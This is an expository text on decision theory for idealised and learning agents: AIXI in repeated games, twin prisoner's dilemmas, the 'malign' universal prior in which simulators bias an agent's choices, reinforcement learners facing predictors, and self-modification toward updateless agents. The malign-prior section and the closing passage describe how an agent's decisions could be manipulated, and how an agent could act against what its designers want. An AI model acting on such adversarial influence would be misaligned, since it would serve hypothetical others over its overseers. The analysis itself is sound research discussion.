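When two AIXI agents play a game, each treats the other as part of its environment, so an accurate hypothesis would have to reproduce the other's moves. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so each agent's hypotheses may not include an accurate one. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the theorem guaranteeing that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth doesn't apply in this case.

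AIXI might still predict well. If its opponent always plays heads, a short program can predict its moves. But the opponent may not play so simply, especially in games where predictable players lose. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the general problem in 1993. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the way the others actually play. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. A tiny class with one strategy per player works if each strategy is a best reply to the others, but then nobody has anything to learn. The class of all computable strategies fails because the best reply to a mixture of them is uncomputable. As with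 joint AIXI, adding that best reply to the class doesn't solve the problem.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to build a class of strategies that works for unknown games. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They provide a solution, a class that contains every computable strategy and a best reply for every reasonable prior over the class.

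"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" proves two results about convergence to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. If the players know the game and repeat it forever, Bayesian players converge to such an equilibrium. This is surprising in matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is random play, because nothing requires a Bayesian to randomise. If the players must also learn the game, Bayes-optimal players may explore too little to converge, but players that use Thompson sampling do converge.

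AIXI's successors can learn to predict one another without any change to the decision rule, but an equilibrium among them can still be bad for all of them.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

With the payoffs used earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), players who meet repeatedly can have an ordinary reason to cooperate. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation is an equilibrium if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. In a single round, neither player can retaliate later, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

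A dualistic agent defects against its twin, since defecting is worth 1 more for any fixed probability that the twin cooperates.

An agent that predicts its own action along with its twin's might have these beliefs:

| Agent's move | Twin's move | Probability | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.45 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.05 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.05 | 3 |
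| Defect | Defect | 0.45 | 1 |

Overall, the agent assigns probability 0.5 to its twin cooperating. But given that the agent cooperates, the twin cooperates with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Given that the agent defects, the twin cooperates with probability 0.1, so defecting has an expected payoff of only 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, and the agent therefore cooperates.

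With these payoffs, the agent cooperates only if the twin's probability of cooperating is more than 0.5 higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding gap only had to exceed 0.001 for the agent to take one box. An agent can therefore take one box because of a weak correlation and still defect against an opponent that resembles it quite closely.

### How an agent could recognise its copy

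Meulemans and colleagues show how such beliefs could arise from experience. Two identical agents play the game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round, so neither fears retaliation. Neither knows that they are identical. Each assigns probability $\alpha$ to its opponent being an exact copy, and $1-\alpha$ to its opponent's policy being drawn independently from a common distribution.

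Let $\beta$ be the agent's current probability that it faces a copy, and let $c$ be the chance that an independent opponent would cooperate. Cooperating is worth $2\beta+2(1-\beta)c$, and defecting is worth $1+2(1-\beta)c$. The difference is $2\beta-1$, so the agent cooperates exactly when it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

Since the agents are copies, they always make the same move, and every match is evidence for the copy hypothesis. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection,

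$$\beta_k=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect in all $k$ rounds against a defecting opponent. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.3$ and that $m_k$ falls as follows:

| Rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | defect |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.42 | defect |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.52 | cooperate |

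Both agents cooperate in the third round, which is another match, so their confidence keeps rising and they cooperate from then on.

Eventual cooperation depends on the prior. If policies that always defect have half of the prior weight, $m_k$ never falls below 0.5 and $\beta_k$ never exceeds 0.46. The agents then defect forever, although they are identical, because an opponent that always defects explains the record well enough without being a copy. In general, the agents eventually cooperate only if $\alpha$ exceeds $m_\infty/(1+m_\infty)$, where $m_\infty$ is the limit of $m_k$.

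Meulemans and colleagues think a universal prior favours a large $\alpha$, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this comparison includes only one different opponent. An agent has a vast number of possible opponents, and the weights of the universes containing them add up. Their total may rival the weight of the universe with the copy, depending on how many bits the universal machine needs to encode "run the same program twice". So the choice of machine, which can determine AIXI's answer to Newcomb's problem, may also determine whether copies cooperate.

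### Embedded equilibria

Nash equilibrium can't describe this cooperation, because it asks what a player would gain by changing its move while everyone else's stays fixed. Meulemans and colleagues define a replacement. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best reply to its own beliefs, with its next action counted as evidence, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. In an infinitely repeated game with known payoffs, agents that predict themselves converge to an approximate version of this equilibrium under two conditions:

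- Their beliefs contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including their own behaviour.
- Their beliefs give every possible history a positive probability.

If both twins are certain to cooperate, correct predictions don't settle what would accompany a defection, because a defection never happens. An *embedded equilibrium* therefore adds a shared rule for these cases. The rule matters a great deal:

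- Suppose the twins both cooperate 99% of the time and both defect 1% of the time. Given that one defects, so does the other, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating 2.
- Suppose instead that each twin defects by accident 1% of the time, independently of the other. Defecting is then worth 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98, and cooperating 0.99 × 2 = 1.98.

As the 1% shrinks towards zero, both rules predict that the twins always cooperate, but cooperation is an equilibrium only under the first. A causalist and an evidentialist can use the same definition and disagree about the rule. Meulemans and colleagues would choose a rule that reflects real links between the agents, such as shared genes or code.

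Truly independent accidents would undermine the cooperation. By the convergence theorem, the agents would learn the true probabilities, and an agent that conditions on the action it performs would then value defecting at 2.98 and cooperating at 1.98. Exploring with independent random moves would have the same effect. In the repeated game, the evidential link comes only from uncertainty about which policies the players are running, and it disappears once the agents have seen enough independent mistakes to learn how often each player cooperates.

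Subjective embedded equilibrium constrains behavior much less outside repeated games with known payoffs. If agents must also learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium under some beliefs, for the same reason that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following any policy.

The convergence results assume a grain of truth, so Meulemans and colleagues also have to show that an agent with a broad prior can have one. Their framework, embedded universal predictive intelligence, covers all computable universes and those that contain its own agents. They build it with either reflective oracles or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. This device answers queries about the predictions of a mixture of programs that can themselves query the device. It requires all agents to share one prior and limits them to planning a fixed number of steps ahead. Meulemans and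 colleagues support the framework with proofs and worked examples, but no experiments.

### Evidence or a mistaken belief about causes

These agents reason evidentially, so their cooperation is of a familiar kind. Meulemans and colleagues add an explanation of where the correlation between the agents' actions comes from and a proof about the outcome of learning.

They also prove that, averaged over the agent's own prior, beliefs that link the agent to its environment predict at least as well as beliefs that treat the two as unrelated. This supports holding such beliefs, but it doesn't show that the agent should base its choices on them. A causalist could use them to predict that its twin will defect, and then defect as well.

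An agent that doesn't predict its own actions can also cooperate, for a different reason. Meulemans and colleagues replace the copy hypothesis with an environment that copies the agent's action and returns it as the opponent's move. If this environment has prior weight $\alpha$, the formula for $\beta_k$ and every number in the table of rounds stay the same. The agent cooperates because it falsely believes that its move will cause the other player's, and two identical agents never observe anything that contradicts this belief.

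AIXI's list contains such a program, since a percept may depend on the action just before it. AIXI may therefore cooperate with its twin after all, and patience makes this more likely. Suppose only two programs matter, one that copies AIXI's move and one that always defects, and that the copying program has weight $\beta$. With $n$ rounds left, AIXI can cooperate once to find out which is running. Compared with always defecting, this changes its expected total by

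$$2n\beta+(n-1)(1-\beta)-n=(n+1)\beta-1$$

With nine rounds left, the experiment is worthwhile if $\beta$ exceeds 0.1. The twin has the same beliefs and experiments in the same round, so each sees the other cooperate and concludes that the copying program is correct. This is a simplified calculation from AIXI's equation, not a published theorem, but it shows that a plain decision rule doesn't force AIXI to defect. As in Newcomb's problem, AIXI can get the same reward as an evidential agent by holding a false belief.

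### Simulators inside the universal prior

AIXI's hypotheses may contain agents too, since intelligent life may evolve in some universes with short programs. Paul Christiano argued that the inhabitants could deliberately bias the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) fleshed out this argument and gave it its usual name. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth calls the universe of the predicting agent Predictoria and that of the simulators Adversaria. The argument runs as follows:

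1. Adversaria has simple laws, and a civilisation evolves there that wants to influence decisions in other universes.
2. It simulates many simple universes from the point of view of agents who are about to make important decisions.
3. Just after such a decision, it alters the simulation to reward or punish the choice.
4. A program that runs Adversaria and prints what one simulated agent sees can match everything the agent in Predictoria has seen. The evidence therefore can't rule it out, and it affects the agent's estimate of what each action will bring.

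Suppose one action is really worth 10 and another 8. The simulators prefer the second, so they give 0 for the first and 8 for the second. If their programs have a combined weight of $w$, AIXI values the first action at $10(1-w)$ and the second at 8. It switches to the second once $w$ exceeds 0.2, and in Predictoria it then earns 8 instead of 10.

AIXI treats the punishment as an ordinary effect of its action in one of its possible environments, so it does no acausal reasoning here. The simulators' plan still changes what happens in Predictoria, even though the two universes have no causal contact. An agent that ignores acausal dependence can therefore still be subject to acausal influence.

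The threat resembles a dogmatic prior, but it doesn't require a contrived universal machine. It also challenges the informal argument that hypotheses with arbitrary punishments and rewards roughly cancel out on a natural machine, because simulators with goals would have reasons to favour some actions over others.

### How much weight the simulators could have

The argument depends on program length. Wei Dai, in a reply that Wyeth quotes, compares two programs with the same laws of physics. The program for the real Predictoria must also specify Predictoria's starting conditions and where to find the agent. The program for a simulation must also specify Adversaria's starting conditions and where to find the simulation. It doesn't need to describe the simulators' technology separately, because that technology develops as the program runs.

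If the real program took 800 bits, a 790-bit program for the simulation would have 1,024 times its weight, and an 810-bit one would have about a thousandth of its weight. Nobody can estimate the lengths nearly that precisely.

Dai suggests that a civilisation could run a trillion simulations, each with roughly the weight of the real Predictoria. However, the simulations may have about the same total weight as a single one. If a program has to pick one simulation from a numbered list, the number takes about 40 bits, which divides each simulation's weight by about a trillion.

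Wyeth changed his mind because of the other part of the comparison, the bits needed to locate the agent. The universal prior does not assume that observations come from a reasoning agent. They could equally be readings from inside a star, so the program for the real universe needs extra bits to specify where the robot's sensors are. A program in which simulators produce the observations can omit many of these bits, because simulators care only about decision-makers and have already singled them out by choosing what to simulate. Wyeth considers the prior mistaken on this point, since anything that reasons about our universe is part of it. The weakness thus comes from AIXI's dualism, and a prior suited to embedded agents might not have it.

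Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'" because the attack has many requirements. Adversaria must be simple, evolve life fairly early, and have the computing power for many simulations. Its inhabitants must care about other universes and may have to coordinate with rival simulators. They couldn't predict those rivals by running the universal prior, since no computable universe can run it. The agent in Predictoria must also be able to work out what the simulators want.

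Experience should also weaken the threat. Each important decision that passes without interference is evidence against simulators who would have interfered then. Only about a million descriptions are shorter than 20 bits, so the number of moments that can be specified that briefly is limited. Wyeth concludes that the agent should eventually learn that nobody will intervene, but the possibility of intervention could affect important decisions for many years before that.

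A universal mixture is guaranteed to predict well overall, but it can still make a few errors at the worst possible moments. If the true program takes 800 bits, the mixture's lifetime prediction loss is at most about 800 bits, which is enough to allow such errors. One commenter on Wyeth's post proposed using only programs below a certain length and running time, which keeps a similar guarantee. Another replied that the limit on running time would probably exclude our universe, and that the search might instead find a program that is itself a clever predictor with goals. Such a program could predict correctly until a false prediction served its goals.

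David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior, but follows from a more general argument about simulations. If he is right, replacing AIXI's prior would not remove the problem.

### Refusing to cooperate with simulators

Another commenter on Wyeth's post saw the malign prior as a problem of decision theory. Simulators have a reason to run their simulations only if the agent would give in. An agent whose policy is to ignore them would remove that reason, much as an FDT agent hopes to deter blackmailers. AIXI can't reason this way, because it takes the weights of its hypotheses as given and compares only the consequences of its actions within them.

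The reply was that any decision theory needs a model of the situation, and that the model comes from the prior. An agent with malign hypotheses expects most of its options to turn out badly. It doesn't see this as an attack, and it would need some other belief to justify setting the expectation aside. The proposed defence also needs an account of how the simulators' behaviour depends on the agent's policy, which its proponent admitted he couldn't formalise. Some writers argue that updateless agents are similarly vulnerable.

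### The upper bound in a world with other agents

Legg and Hutter's score averages over computable environments, none of which contains a second AIXI, so the theorem that AIXI has the highest score doesn't cover encounters between two AIXIs. Reflective oracles extend the class of environments, but two reflective AIXI agents that regard their moves as independent still receive a payoff of only 1 each in a one-shot twin prisoner's dilemma. Two self-predicting agents that believe strongly enough in their similarity receive 2 each.

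The malign prior is a different problem, which arises even when AIXI is the only agent in its universe. AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior, whatever that prior contains. But if simulators have enough weight in it, an agent with the same decision rule but a less vulnerable prior would get more reward in the actual world.

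## Experiments with learning agents facing predictors

Nobody can run AIXI, so experiments with predictors use reinforcement learners, computable programs that adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive. When such a learner plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, it reliably learns to take one box with one kind of predictor but not with another. People in online debates about AIXI often make the broader claim that any such learner would soon take one box because one-boxing pays more, which would mean that trial and error can replace acausal reasoning whenever the problem repeats.

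### Predicting the act or the policy

Suppose the predictor's forecast matches the learner's choice in 99% of rounds, even when the learner chooses at random. One-boxing then averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in a single game. A learner that keeps a running average of the payoff from each action will learn to take one box after a few tries. For this learner, the predictor is an ordinary environment that responds to actions.

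Suppose the predictor knows the learner's policy but not its random choices. The predictor draws an independent sample from that policy and fills the opaque box if the sample is "one box". If the policy takes one box with probability $p$, the box is full with probability $p$, whatever the learner does in that round.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes both | Average for the whole policy |
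|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Within each row, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one. (Where a policy never takes an action, the table shows what that action would pay.) But the last column shows that the best policy is to always take one box. A learner that compares actions while its policy stays fixed is therefore wrong about which policy is best.

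### Ratifiable policies

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out what learners do in such cases in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They generalise Markov decision processes by letting rewards and transitions depend on the policy as well as the action. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. If a trial has the car drive carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are, and the trial will probably favour careful driving. Once everyone knows that the cars are always careful, people start cutting them off, and careful driving works less well than it did in the trial.

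"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" studies value-based learners, which estimate the reward that follows each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. It calls a policy strongly ratifiable if every action the policy takes is among the best available when the environment responds to that policy. Its main theorem is that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one. The theorem assumes that the estimates become accurate for whatever policy the learner converges to, which generally requires the learner to keep trying every action.

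The proof supposes that the learner's policy settles, in which case its estimates approach the true rewards under that policy. If another action gave a higher reward, the learner would eventually find this out and switch to it, so the policy would not have settled. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5, so for any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the opaque box. The only strongly ratifiable policy is therefore to take both boxes, which earns 5 per round, while always taking only the opaque box earns 10.

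A learner that stops exploring can avoid this result. Its estimates then need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, so it can settle on one-boxing and never discover that a single act of two-boxing would pay more. Too little exploration can therefore preserve the better policy here, although it kept AIXI from correcting a dogmatic prior.

The theorem also doesn't show that every learner that keeps exploring ends up taking both boxes, because a learner's policy may never converge. For example, a learner might average all the rewards each action has brought, pick the action with the higher average, and try the other one 1% of the time. While it favours one-boxing, its rare tries at two-boxing usually yield 15. These raise the average for two-boxing above that for one-boxing, so the learner switches. The predictor then expects two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, the reward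 drops to 5, and the learner soon switches back. In the long run it takes one box in about 98% of rounds and earns about 9.9 per round, close to the maximum. If it starts out two-boxing, however, it may never switch, because a single try at one-boxing then usually yields nothing. This is a rough calculation from Bell and colleagues' model, not a simulation they report, but it fits their theorems. They prove that when exploration fades out, two actions can both keep a lasting share of the rounds only if each yields the same reward when the learner always takes it. Always one-boxing yields 10 and always two-boxing yields 5, so if the shares settle, one of them must go to zero.

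### Learners that don't settle

In other problems, a learner may be unable to reach a stable policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death picks a city by sampling from the agent's policy, and the agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that always strongly favours the action with the higher estimate can't split its choices evenly, so it never converges.

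A softmax learner can mix actions, because it gives a higher probability to those that look better without committing to one. Its "temperature", which controls how randomly it acts, falls over time. To test it, Bell and colleagues changed the problem so that meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which earns about 6.7. They ran at least 20,000 simulations for each cooling rate, and counted a run as a success if, after 5,000 rounds, the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more, compared with the 5 it would earn by always going there. The learner reliably found the mixed policy if its temperature fell slowly enough.

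Slow cooling doesn't always make a softmax learner's policy converge. "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" gives a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy mixes them evenly, but in which the expected updates push a softmax learner away from that mixture. The paper proves that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. It also conjectures that neither this learner nor one that favours the action it estimates to be best settles on a policy in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a loss is worth -10, and the opponent plays with the same probabilities as the learner. The evidence for this is weaker: a picture of the dynamics and five plotted runs for each kind of learner. In the second learner's runs, the swings between actions get longer and longer.

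### Environments that simulate the agent

A predictor can also work out what the agent would do in a situation it isn't in. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) presents a library of "extended environments", which run copies of the agent to decide its rewards. In one, Tempting Button, each room has a button with probability 0.25. If there is a button, the agent gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. If there isn't, the agent's action makes no difference, and the environment simulates what it would have done had there been a button, giving −1 if it would have pushed and 1 if it wouldn't.

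Pushing a button that is there has no downside, then or later. But an agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages 0.5. As in the coin game, the agent must give up a sure gain in one branch to do well in another. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds. An agent that pushes a share $s$ of the buttons averages $0.5 - s$, so we can estimate roughly how often each one pushed from its score, assuming its copies pushed equally often.

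| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Implied share of buttons pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | nearly 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that decided by coin toss whether to push each button, which would average 0. PPO's higher score need not reflect any understanding of the rules, since an agent that pushed a random three-quarters of the buttons would score about the same. A2C and PPO adjust their action probabilities directly instead of choosing by estimated values. Bell and colleagues left open how learners of this type would do, and in this environment they also fail.

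Alexander and colleagues also propose a score modelled on Legg and Hutter's:

$$\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum now runs over computable extended environments with bounded total reward, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. Two agents that behave identically in every situation they can reach have the same score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but they can differ on this one, because an extended environment may simulate them in situations they would never reach. AIXI's theorem doesn't establish which agent scores highest on this measure. Alexander and colleagues define the score only for computable agents, so AIXI doesn't have one. They acknowledge that the score depends on the choice of universal machine, as Legg and Hutter's does.

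Alexander and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a modification called the reality check. Before acting, the agent checks whether it would really have taken the actions in its history. If not, it freezes and repeats one fixed action. This never happens when the history is real, so the modification changes nothing in an ordinary environment. It does help in an environment that rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. A learner's behaviour depends on its rewards, so the simulated history soon contains actions it wouldn't have taken, and the simulated copy freezes. The real agent then only has to repeat its first action to be rewarded, which is easy to learn. They combined a standard pole-balancing task with this environment and with one that rewards the agent for acting as it would with half its learning rate. Over 10,000 episodes and ten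 seeds, the reality check clearly improved both DQN and PPO.

This success is narrow, because the modified agent doesn't work out which behaviour the environment rewards and would fail in an environment that punished freezing. But the result shows that changing an agent's purely hypothetical behaviour can raise its real rewards.

### Choosing among policies

A learner can avoid the trap in the first table by assigning values to whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, wrote the first working program for a simple version of Kosoy and Appel's agent and gave it Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ reads the policy, so if the agent takes one box with probability $p$, its expected reward is

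$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\,]+(1-p)$$

The expected payoff changes with $p$, the probability of taking one box, at a rate of $10(2\alpha-1)-1$, which is positive when the predictor's accuracy $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

The result confirms that the program works, but it isn't evidence about learning. Aryal and colleagues give the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they note that nothing remains to be learned. The worst-case rule also appears to have no effect in this test, because the agent has no uncertainty about its environment. Any program that searched over policies with the same formula would make the same choice. The agent does learn in another experiment, where it must avoid a slot machine that occasionally costs 1,000, but that experiment has no predictor.

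### Language models

Training can put a language model in much the same position as a learner facing a policy-sampling predictor. In 2026, researchers trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator got −1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If $k$ of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores $(2k-17)/15$ and a defecting one scores $2k/15$. Defecting therefore always scores 17/15 (about 1.13) more, even though a model that always cooperated would get a higher payoff than one that always defected.

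After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 questions about attitudes from DTBench, a multiple-choice test, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers designed the training to make the effect easy to observe, and they have no estimate of its size in ordinary training.

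Without such training, many models lean the other way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player, sampling each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of samples, but never at a score of 100%. GPT-4o seemed to choose largely at random.

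The models' written reasoning suggests that many treat the score as the probability that the other player will make the same choice, which is how an evidential agent would use it. But some cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. The models also didn't learn from rewards during the test, and their training data included human arguments about such games, so their cooperation is weak evidence about what a learner would discover for itself.

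Tests of this kind provide even less evidence about updateless reasoning. Emery Cooper reviewed the attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with EDT. She thinks that EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer on 13 of them, and that only 2 separate ordinary EDT from the updateless theories.

### Whether the results carry over to AIXI

The outcome would be different for AIXI because, unlike the learners that Bell and colleagues studied, it plans with explicit models of its environment and, apart from ties, never acts at random. An independent sample from a deterministic agent's policy always matches its action, so the two predictors in this section would behave identically. AIXI would then see a full box whenever it took one box and an empty box whenever it took both, and would have good reason to conclude that its action determines the contents.

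It must first try one-boxing, and repetition makes this more attractive than it is in a single game. Suppose $n$ rounds remain, and AIXI gives weight $w$ to programs that match the box to its action and the rest to programs that leave the box empty. Compared with always taking both boxes, trying one box and continuing if it pays changes AIXI's expected total by

$$999{,}000\,n\,w-1{,}000\,(1-w)$$

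With 100 rounds left, $w$ needs to exceed only about 0.00001 instead of 0.001, so the matching program can be up to 16 bits longer than the competing program instead of 9. This is a simplified calculation from AIXI's equation, and a sufficiently unfavorable prior could still prevent the attempt. A computable predictor can't sample AIXI's policy, so it would have to reason about AIXI or rely on its record.

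Even a causal agent has a reason to take one box if the predictor relies on the agent's past choices. If the predictor fills the box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round, one-boxing costs $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 in the next round. Any agent that gives the next round more than a thousandth as much weight as the current one will therefore take one box. A learner that cares only about the current round, as in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, doesn't have this reason to one-box.

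## Arguments about whether to build an updateless agent

An agent that can rewrite its own program can also change its decision rule, and CDT and EDT both sometimes favour doing so. Supporters of UDT conclude that designers should build an updateless agent from the start. Their argument relies only on what causal and evidential agents would choose by their own standards, so it doesn't assume that one-boxing or refusing the $10 is rational.

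### The argument from self-modification

Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that knows somebody is about to copy it and make it play the twin prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it keeps its decision rule, both will defect and each will get a payoff of 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy inherits the change and each gets 2. The rewrite causes the later cooperation in the ordinary way, so the CDT agent chooses to rewrite itself and stops following CDT.

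AIXI could reach a similar decision. None of its hypotheses describes it editing its own program, but it could build another machine. Suppose it expected a predictor to read that machine's program, offer the machine Transparent Newcomb and pass the winnings to AIXI. AIXI would then build a machine that leaves the thousand when it sees the million, and so doesn't follow AIXI's own decision rule.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it. They consider a decision theory "in some sense inconsistent" if it recommends switching to another. A UDT agent already does what it would have wanted to commit to, so it should have no reason to make commitments or rewrite itself.

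The proof covers the version of UDT that chooses a complete policy. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting. In a fair world, where results depend only on outward behaviour, the two have the same expected utility, so rewriting is never strictly better. Demski and his co-authors find the theorem unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust its later decisions.

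Dai's original version of UDT chooses its response to each observation separately, so it can end up in a poor equilibrium. In the game that pays 10 for answering "stag" twice and 4 for answering "rabbit" twice, it answers "rabbit" if it expects its other answer to be "rabbit", though it would do better to rewrite itself to answer "stag" both times.

Demski and colleagues prove that the original version tiles only under further assumptions. One assumption rules out coordination failures like this one. Another requires the agent to estimate the value of a later choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be. They admit that this requirement is strong, and they present all their results as mathematical sketches.

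In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares claim more tentatively that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems. In their example, an FDT agent holding a blackmail letter doesn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because she reasons that an agent who would switch would receive more such letters.

### What the successor would do

A CDT agent has this incentive only for dealings that begin after it rewrites itself. Suppose it can write a successor at noon, and the successor will face two Newcomb problems that evening. One predictor will read the successor's program at 1 p.m. The other read the original agent's program at 11 a.m. and worked out what successor it would write. Each is right 99% of the time. At noon, the CDT agent values the possible successors as follows, where $p$ is its probability that the 11 a.m. predictor filled the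 box:

| When the predictor reads the program | Successor takes one box | Successor takes both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 p.m. | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 11 a.m. | 1,000,000$p$ dollars | 1,000,000$p$ + 1,000 dollars |

The agent therefore writes a successor that takes one box in the late problem and both in the early one. The 11 a.m. predictor has probably foreseen this and left the box empty. The two sets of boxes look identical that evening, but the successor treats them differently because of when each predictor read the program.

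Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment of creation as having "magical significance" for the successor a CDT agent would build. The successor acts as if it controls things that depend logically on its choice, but only if they come causally after its creation. Any agents it builds will keep that moment as their cut-off.

Soares and Fallenstein show how somebody could exploit the cut-off. A researcher has a copy of a CDT agent's original program, and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident of being paid. Before the researcher decides, the agent can bind itself never to pay. If it were an agent that would do so, the researcher could deduce this from the original program and would not release the virus. But the CDT agent regards the researcher's prediction as independent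 of what it does now. If it expects the virus, it declines to bind itself, because it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million. It might even pay up to $49 million to stop somebody else from making the change.

Choosing policies instead of acts doesn't solve this problem. Soares and Fallenstein note that an updateless agent that counts only causal effects still pays, because it ignores the logical link between itself and the program the researcher has studied. Self-modification can thus lead a CDT agent towards updatelessness without leading it to full acausal reasoning.

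They say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons, but its cut-off depends on what the agent already knows. In the example above, an evidential agent would treat its choice of successor as evidence about the 11 a.m. forecast, so its successor would one-box in both problems. But in the coin game, if the agent knew at noon that the coin had landed tails, its choice of successor could not be evidence for heads, so its successor would take the $10, while a UDT agent would refuse it.

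In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Wyeth accepts that sufficiently powerful agents would choose to become updateless, "but only for future decisions", and sees no strong reason for them to disregard what they have already learned. Supporters of UDT reply that if agents want to stop updating as soon as possible, there seems little point in building them to update at all. Wyeth answers that a new agent knows much less about the world than its designers do.

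### Paying for gains in other worlds

Suppose a new agent's prior gives probability 0.9 to world A and 0.1 to world B, and its designers know that they live in A. Every day in A, somebody asks the agent for $10. Every day in B, a predictor gives the agent $1,000 if it would have paid in A. Under the prior, the expected value of a policy of paying is 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 10 = 91 dollars a day. A UDT agent therefore pays every day, even after it learns that it is in A.

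Wyeth calls such payments a tax to universes that the designers know are not their own. He compares the result to the malign prior, because in both cases hypothetical worlds influence what an agent does in the actual one. If the designers care only about their own world, they lose $10 a day and get nothing for it. Wyeth counts this as an alignment failure (the agent doesn't do what its designers want), even if the agent is otherwise successful.

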